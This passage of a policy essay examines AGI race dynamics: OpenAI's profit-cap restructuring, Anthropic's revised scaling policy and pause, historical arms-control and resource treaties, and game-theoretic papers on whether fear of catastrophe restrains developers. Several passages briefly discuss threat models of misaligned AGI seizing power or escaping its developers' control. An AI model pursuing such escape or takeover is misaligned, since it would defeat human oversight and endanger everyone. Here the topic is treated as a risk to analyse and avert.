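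OpenAI's limit on profits had more legal force. The company created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains that Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could receive up to 100 times that amount. Profits above investors' caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the cap was a way to share the benefits and also removed an incentive to capture unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophic.

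The cap lasted until OpenAI needed much more money. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. Altman gave employees another reason in a May 2025 letter, writing that the capped structure made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

That reasoning works against the cap's value as insurance. With many successful companies, few investors would make a hundredfold return, so keeping the cap would cost them little. The cap would matter most if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, which is when everyone else would need it.

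OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company. In a simplified comparison, investors put in 10 and the cap is 100 times their investment:

| Total value created | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 25% stake |
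|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,500 |

The Foundation's stake is better for the public if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it does extremely well. OpenAI said the Foundation would receive extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. That would restore some of the lost benefit, but 15 years is a long wait for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

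The smaller share may still be easier to believe in. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that OpenAI put the Foundation's endowment at about $130 billion. The Foundation has started programmes in disease research and protection against AI risks. California's attorney general said he had secured concessions to ensure the charity's assets served their intended purpose, so someone outside OpenAI can object if the assets are used for something else.

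The Foundation also formally controls the company. But *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned website by critics of the restructuring, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Directors with duties to investors will often have to decide how much weight to give the public's interests. The mission they oversee has also changed, and the latest version drops the word "safely", according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

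### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety promise had the same problem. In September 2023, the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes two reasons the company gave for changing its policy. The first was that if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

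The original pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

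Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It will adopt much stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt, but it works only if the players can see what the others are doing. Anthropic also promises a public risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early.

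Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy revision at first, but came to prefer honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They still worry that the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, and that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more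 than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers a six-week delay substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

A competitor can learn more from Anthropic's pause than from a pledge, because Anthropic gave up something while the race was still close. Amodei called the delays costly, and OpenAI says its own September pause had a real competitive cost. Anthropic's shares still jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But neither pause obliges the company to pause again, and the White House accord that both companies signed in September is also voluntary.

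Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. That is another promise only Anthropic can enforce, but he also wants legislation. He proposes independent testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on self-improving AI, and he would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release. A law like this would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, because its American competitors would have to accept the same limits. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind, and none of his principles would require the winner to share its gains.

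## What happened when rivals planned ahead for other technologies?

American law can't bind Chinese AI developers, so a plan for sharing AGI would eventually need cooperation between governments that distrust each other. Such governments have planned ahead together before, for atomic energy, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed. Competing chip makers did something similar for their industry.

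| Case | Future described | When | Who stood to lose | Enforcement | Rivalry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1944–46 | Atomic power and medicine, with no national bombs | Just before and after the first bomb | The United States its monopoly, the Soviet Union its secrecy | International ownership of dangerous plants; no agreement on punishment | Rose |
| Antarctica, 1959 | A continent for peace and science | Before mining was practical | Countries with territorial claims, but only slightly | Inspection of any station at any time | Fell |
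| Outer space, 1967 | No national territory, no nuclear weapons in orbit | Before the Moon landing | Nobody very much | Almost none in orbit | The race to the Moon continued |
| Deep seabed, 1982 | Minerals as the "common heritage of mankind" | Before commercial mining | Countries with mining companies | A licensing authority, with no power over countries that stayed out | Dispute until the rules changed |
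| Computer chips, 1992–2016 | Ever smaller transistors, by set dates | Up to 15 years ahead | Companies that fell behind | None needed | Continued, probably faster |

Atomic energy is the closest match to AGI. People knew early on that it could transform the world, and the country in the lead seriously considered giving up its advantage.

### A race against a rival that had stopped

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that uranium atoms could split. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), once the news was public, three other physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other. Szilard tried to persuade them to keep quiet, but his plan needed everyone's cooperation, and it ended when Frédéric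 Joliot-Curie's team refused and published the crucial measurement in April 1939. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project.

Szilard then supported an American bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. A badly run committee oversaw the American programme for its first three years, on a total budget of about $15 million. British results persuaded Washington to take the programme seriously, and the United States spent $1.8 billion on it over the next three years. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed one American in every thousand. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943. Ord thinks the Germans probably never considered the fast-neutron design that a uranium bomb needs.

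According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided in 1942 against an atomic bomb project on the American scale, so the supposed race mainly led the United States to speed up a dangerous technology by itself. Fear of Germany clearly sped up the bomb, but that fear was reasonable at first, because the scientists knew that Germany had discovered fission and couldn't see how little it was doing with the discovery.

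Continuing the Manhattan Project is harder to defend than starting it, because by the end of 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, but very few of his colleagues did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Belief in a race with Germany had started the project, but by then it had money, staff, another enemy and an almost finished weapon.

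That same August, Stalin launched a crash programme to build his own bomb. The first race, which one side had largely abandoned, therefore helped to start a second that both sides pursued intensively.

### Bohr's proposal

The physicist Niels Bohr learned of the Allied atomic bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944, a year before the first test. He expected atomic energy to revolutionise industry and transport in the long run. But he warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union while the two were still allies. He proposed that countries open their industry and military preparations to each other in return for a guarantee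 of common security and a part in the new industries.

In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr suggested a way for governments to begin talks without giving away secrets. They could ask each other what they would do if physics that everybody already knew about led to something that called for exceptional action. Nobody would have to say how far their own work had got. He also thought that discussing concessions would show each government whether the others were sincere.

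Above all, he wanted the Americans to act early. Once preparations for a race were well advanced, he wrote, an offer could look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce."

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt in August 1944 believing he had made an impression. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that Bohr had mainly made Roosevelt think he might be a security risk. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret. The record of their conversation, which Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, states that the suggestion of telling the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted".

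An earlier offer probably wouldn't have won Stalin over. Bohr was right that there was time, since Stalin's crash programme was still a year away. But Stalin saw scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets, and his spies were already getting them from the Manhattan Project. An earlier offer would still have spared the Americans from hiding a project he already knew about.

### A plan built around hope

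After the war, American officials took international control more seriously than Roosevelt had. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on it, and David Lilienthal led the committee's consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants' plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

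The consultants proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all uranium ore and run all the dangerous plants. Countries would keep only activities that could not contribute to a bomb. The consultants rejected the more obvious scheme of letting each country run its own reactors and sending inspectors to check that nobody made bombs. Reactors that produce power can also produce plutonium, and they concluded that no inspection system could reliably stop competing nations from diverting it.

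This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation, whatever its owner said. If countries had been allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have had to work out what each mine was for.

The consultants also described a good future: large reactors generating electricity within a few years, new tools for biology and perhaps treatments for cancer. They believed that safeguards could succeed only if they were "built around these hopeful prospects", mainly because an agency that could only forbid things would attract the sort of people who had joined Prohibition squads in the 1920s, fall behind the science and miss new ways of cheating. An agency that developed atomic energy itself could hire excellent scientists and would know at least as much as the cheats. The plan used the vision mainly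 to produce competent inspectors, which could have worked even if the governments involved went on disliking each other.

But the hopeful part of the plan also created dangers. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would dominate if the system collapsed. A government that seized one of these plants might make a bomb within a year. The plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, so that countries could use it for power but not for weapons unless they built complex installations to purify it. Zaidi and Dafoe say this isn't technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. If Oppenheimer and his colleagues could be wrong about a technology that already existed, detailed plans for AGI deserve some suspicion.

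### Who goes first?

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), offered a vision of a "fairer, better, surer life" and a choice between "World Peace or World Destruction". It also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, who could not use a Security Council veto to protect themselves. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the Acheson–Lilienthal plan deliberately omitted enforcement because its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

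Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

On paper, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted atomic energy without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about the order of steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only after a full system of control was working. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed at the start. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, compared Baruch's offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He said Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both before the United States decided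 whether to keep playing.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to bring it about. One was a conflict between transparency and security. As an invented example, suppose the Americans needed to see 70% of Soviet industrial sites to rule out a secret bomb programme, but Soviet leaders feared that showing more than 30% would give American bombers a list of targets. No inspection rule can satisfy both sides when there is such a gap. Cleverer diplomacy could not have solved this unless the Soviet Union feared attack less or the Americans had a less intrusive way to find a bomb programme.

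Many American officials also thought failure would do them little harm. Few looked more than about a decade ahead, and they were sure of keeping their lead for that long, so they saw little need to guard against losing the race. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Yet two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Stalin's crash programme began.

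By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet side was no more sincere. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, reports that in November, after the Americans criticised the Soviet position for leaving out international control, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies while his scientists went on building the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise concludes that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb.

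At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had publicly described much the same future, but neither believed that the other wanted it, so they did not share a vision in the sense that matters for a race.

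The talks probably made little difference to the pace of the arms race, because neither country slowed its programme while they lasted. The talks could have sped up the race, because Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee thought this acceptable, partly because it doubted that any such country could build a bomb in five years.

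The plan also came up in American arguments about war. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Bohr had worried that an offer might look like coercion, and Eliot was proposing an explicit threat. Truman did not take this advice. The public was tired of war, and officials thought the Soviet Union was years away from getting the bomb. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

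### Antarctica and outer space

In December 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. They reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and banned military bases and nuclear explosions there. They also allowed each other's observers to inspect any station at any time.

Seven of the signatories claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952, an Argentine party fired over the heads of British scientists at Hope Bay. The treaty does not resolve the dispute. Countries keep their existing claims and may not make new ones, and nothing they do while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens anyone's case. The signatories agreed on how to behave without settling the underlying principle, much like the judges in Sunstein's account of legal agreement.

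Still, the treaty's vision of peaceful science probably succeeded largely because so little stood in its way. Nobody could make money from Antarctic minerals in 1959. The inspections are also good evidence, because Soviet governments resisted foreign inspectors at home until the 1980s but let Americans inspect their Antarctic stations, which had no bomb factories.

The treaty faced a somewhat harder test after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments became more interested in Antarctic minerals. They spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining and adopted them in 1988, but Australia and France refused to accept them. In 1991, the governments agreed to ban mining instead. Thirty years of working together must have helped them agree, but no company was ready to mine in Antarctica, so they again gave up little by banning it.

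The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when both were trying to put people on the Moon and neither could be sure of getting there first. They declared the exploration of space to be the "province of all mankind" and agreed that no country could claim the Moon as territory or put nuclear weapons in orbit. Of the five cases, this one best fits the veil of uncertainty, because each government gave up a claim it might never have been able to make in exchange for its rival doing the same.

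The United States and the Soviet Union kept racing after they signed the Outer Space Treaty, and Americans landed on the Moon two and a half years later. The treaty barred both countries from claiming territory there, but the two governments mostly wanted the prestige of being first, which no treaty could divide between them. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was a smaller concession than it seemed, because both sides already had missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead from the ground.

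Agreement has weakened as the use of space has become more practical. The Moon Agreement of 1979 described the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join it. An official who ran the National Space Council under Trump, quoted in Scott's *Beyond the Space Race*, denied that space is a global commons, a common heritage or a public good. Governments had been able to agree on "province of all mankind" partly because the phrase did not specify who would own what.

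### Sharing out the seabed

In the 1960s, many people expected companies to soon start collecting manganese nodules, lumps of metal scattered across the deep ocean floor. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 with no votes against it.

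Agreement on the principle broke down over the details. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal estimated value to an International Seabed Authority. The Authority would choose one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise, and the applicant would mine the other. As when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, this gives the company a good reason to make the two sites equal.

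But the convention required much more than this. Miners might have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and they would face limits on production that protected mines on land. Rich countries would help to pay for the Enterprise. Everyone knew which countries these terms would burden, because only a few industrial countries had companies that could mine the seabed. President Reagan refused to sign, partly because he objected to the transfer of technology. Britain and West Germany also stayed out.

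By the early 1990s, commercial mining still hadn't started and the expected riches seemed a long way off. A new agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures on commercial terms. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most rich countries then accepted the convention, but the US Senate has never approved it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

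The countries with the best technology could refuse the terms and wait, and after twelve years they got better ones. A leading AI power could do the same with a treaty on benefit sharing. But the system of reserved sites survived the revision, so the miners were willing to share something as long as they kept their technology and their freedom to produce.

### The chip makers' timetable

In 1992, American chip makers drew up a joint forecast of what their technology would need to do over the next 15 years. They updated it regularly, and companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s. No company had to reveal secrets or share profits to take part. The final edition appeared in 2016.

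The roadmap solved a coordination problem. A chip maker depends on many suppliers of machines and materials. A supplier may need most of a decade to develop a new machine, so it has to know what size of transistor its customers will want by then. The roadmap listed such requirements year by year and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet, so companies and universities could see which problems needed work.

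It may also have quickened the pace. Successive editions gave these dates for the generation of chips known as 130 nanometres:

| Edition | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

A company that knows when its competitors plan to reach a milestone has a reason to reach it sooner. If several companies do this, the next edition of the roadmap has to give an earlier date, which they then try to beat. But the roadmap's editors could also have been recording an acceleration with other causes, such as the booming demand for computers in the 1990s. Chip makers had been steadily shrinking transistors for decades before the first roadmap. The roadmap most likely coordinated research and also sped up progress somewhat, though we can't tell how much from the dates alone.

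Of the five visions, rivals believed and acted on this one most fully, and it described faster progress. AI developers who published a joint timetable for new capabilities could expect it to speed up progress in much the same way. A joint list of unsolved safety problems might work differently, since it would direct researchers to those problems, as the roadmap's red entries did.

### How far the comparison goes

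Governments controlled atomic energy in its early years, whereas private companies develop most AI and already sell it throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious level of AI at which a country would have enough. The negotiators of 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while those who negotiate over AGI may have to act before anything comparable has happened.

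Some differences make cooperation easier now than during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Today's great powers know far more about each other and have less reason to treat every gain by a rival as their own loss.

The benefits of AGI are also larger than those in the other cases and harder to pin down. Scott notes that the effects of the space race were largely confined to aerospace and telecommunications. A Moon landing is easy to recognise, but there is no agreed definition of AGI, so two governments that promised to share its benefits could disagree about whether it had arrived. The benefits might come much later than people expect. The seabed negotiators spent years deciding how to divide wealth, and nobody had extracted any of it by the time they revised the rules.

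In these cases, rivals agreed most easily when they had to give up little at the time. That supports MacAskill's suggestion of settling claims on distant star systems early, but it is less encouraging for agreements about control over the most capable models. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, though, and someone who chose biological weapons or the ozone layer might find a different pattern. Zaidi and Dafoe count even the whole atomic episode as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They mention a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They recommend paying less attention to the outcome than to how leaders formed their beliefs and made decisions. An AI developer with a lead of a few months could start by studying Groves's confidence that the Soviet Union was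 far behind.

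## Does a shared danger unite AI developers better than a shared hope?

The American officials who felt sure of their atomic lead in 1946 might have tried harder to reach a deal if someone had convinced them that an arms race would hurt the United States even if it came out ahead. Several writers now argue that a race to superintelligence would hurt even the winner. If they are right, rivals need to agree only on what they want to avoid, not on what society after AGI should look like.

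People who disagree about whether AI should ever govern can still agree on preventing it from killing them. Fear of a common disaster also doesn't depend on a winner keeping its promise to share. But this fear restrains developers only if they think their own victory could lead to disaster, not just a rival's.

### Why the winner might lose

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, break the case for racing into four premises:

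- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some rival is already racing or is likely to.

They start by accepting all four, and argue that racing is still a bad choice. They list five possible catastrophes. Misaligned AGI could seize power, someone could use obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the leader. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand so much over to obedient AI that they couldn't take it back. Only the first goes away if developers learn to make AI do what they intend. So even a developer that trusts its own safety methods more than its rival's has reasons to worry about winning.

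Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop, and developers in a race are especially unwilling to stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of a simple game as their argument proceeds. The last column adds how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

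| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Cooperation reduces the remaining dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33% |

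The second row counts against the hope that fear will be enough, because making a two-sided race more dangerous leaves each developer just as tempted to race alone. *Against racing to AGI* describes racing as no longer dominant in the third row, but racing there is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the fourth row, where cooperation is worth more than a lone victory.

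An even greater danger could turn the race into a game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. If a two-sided race is worth −1 and racing alone is still worth 4, a developer that is sure its rival will race would rather let it win. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, so the developer that seems more reckless could benefit from a shared fear of disaster.

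Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. They also define racing as a contest for domination, which excludes a company that races only for customers. Such a company might accept everything they say about decisive strategic advantage and keep racing.

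### The same premise on both sides

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid to race. They don't defend either assumption.

One state could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be fatal for its owner too. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might hold back: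 it doesn't understand the threat, it doesn't know about the project, or it thinks it could win the race. If it doesn't understand the threat, there is no reason to race it. Such a large project is unlikely to stay secret. And if the rival thinks it could win, the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Their example of the resulting game gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect. The threshold is this low because the example assumes that joint restraint is five times as good as winning alone, which is much of what supporters of racing dispute.

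*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which a state that fears disaster builds superintelligence anyway. In this case, the United States thinks its own system would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. Building therefore halves the risk to the United States, in its government's view. An inspection agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be no safer.

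*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives some reasons to doubt that the fear of war is realistic. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They might take that risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then the race that the fear of war ought to prevent would be nearly over.

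Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that even a controllable superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy. This is a good reason for Congress or the public to oppose a race, but it may not deter the people who expect to be in charge, and they would have the most influence over how fast the project went.

The treaty they proposed in December 2024 would cover only projects to build superintelligence, on the grounds that inspectors could distinguish these from ordinary AI and governments would not yet depend on them. This reasoning was less plausible by late 2026, when the companies suspected of being close to self-improving AI were also selling their models throughout the economy, so an inspector might find forbidden and permitted projects in the same building.

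### A race that AI wins

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, goes further and argues that no human can win the race. He is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and works with the Future of Life Institute. He sees four ways the race could end: somebody stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

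Aguirre thinks the second ending is mostly an illusion. The leader would have to disable its rivals' projects, and nuclear-armed governments that expected this would try to steal or destroy the leader's system first. If several parties finished together, they would either lose control of their systems or face each other with extremely powerful weapons. He expects AGI to absorb power instead of granting it. He says a person commanding a superintelligence would be like a fern running General Motors, even if the bylaws required everyone to obey the fern.

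His historical model is the end of the Cold War. He says the United States and the Soviet Union realized that a nuclear attack could ruin the attacker through nuclear winter even if nobody fired back, and that major arms reductions followed. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because both countries had already built enormous arsenals and could reduce them while keeping enough weapons to deter an attack. An AI developer that stops short of AGI has no comparable deterrent if its rival continues.

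Aguirre's argument depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable, whereas Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. If every developer accepted Aguirre's premise, hostility between them would hardly matter, because nobody would gain anything by building superintelligence first. But the companies expect to control what they build, or at least to have a better chance of doing so than their rivals. Aguirre thinks changing enough minds will probably take either intense public education or a serious AI disaster.

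Aguirre relies on a vision of the future as well as on fear. He proposes "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. Such tools could still speed up medicine and science, so the proposal tries to keep much of what people want from AGI while removing the part worth fighting over. It has less to offer investors, though. Aguirre says the commercial prize is the ability to replace workers, in a world economy that produces about $100 trillion a year, and his tools are supposed to help workers instead.

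A government could also create a danger deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and keeping missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but could become unstable. Sabotage gets harder as developers improve their security, which may leave missiles as the only threat. Better algorithms let a project use fewer chips, making it harder to find. Deterrence also requires every government to believe the threat, so one that missed the warning could start a war by accident.

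### How bad does the disaster have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung and Aguirre, try to work out how great the danger must be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Two states each choose to pause or race. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a disaster for both states, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. If there is a disaster, both states get −C.

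If the states are equally capable and both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing against a state that pauses raises that chance. In the paper's first example, it rises to about 82%. A state that trusts its rival to pause should then pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − 0.5/0.82) − 1.

The fraction 0.5/0.82 compares the chance of winning with and without racing. The less a state gains by racing, the closer the fraction is to 1 and the less frightening the disaster has to be. A second formula gives the point at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For equal states, the two formulas give these results:

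| What the loser gets | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 30% of what the winner gets | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 50% of what the winner gets | C above 0.3 | C above 3.9 |

In this model, if the loser gets nothing, a trusting state will pause only when a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser gets half, 0.3 times as bad is enough. Trusting states would therefore pause over a smaller danger if a shared vision reduced the winner's advantage, and the advantage would need to shrink less if the danger were greater.

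Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues also find a less familiar situation, which they call subversion. Suppose one state has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and both states put C at 2. The leader should pause whatever the follower does. The follower has only a 12% chance if it also pauses, but can raise that to 38% by racing. If losing is worth nothing, it should race.

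Both states fear the same disaster, but the follower has less to lose by risking it. If the loser is guaranteed half of what the winner gets, the follower also does better by pausing. So a leader that wants a pause may have to offer its rival a share of the gains as well as warn it of the danger.

The model leaves out a lot by treating each state as one rational actor making a single choice. Its 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts. The paper also acknowledges that a losing state might go on to build its own superintelligence, in which case a careful winner would not prevent the disaster.

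Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks in November 2023, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Founding an institute requires much less sacrifice than pausing, so these examples show that governments were worried, but not that C was near the threshold.

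### When people know where the edge is

Experiments on climate change offer some evidence on whether a shared danger makes people cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten people play a game for real money. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The players could announce targets and pledges beforehand, but nobody had to keep them.

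Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster, even when they didn't know how much they would lose by missing it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

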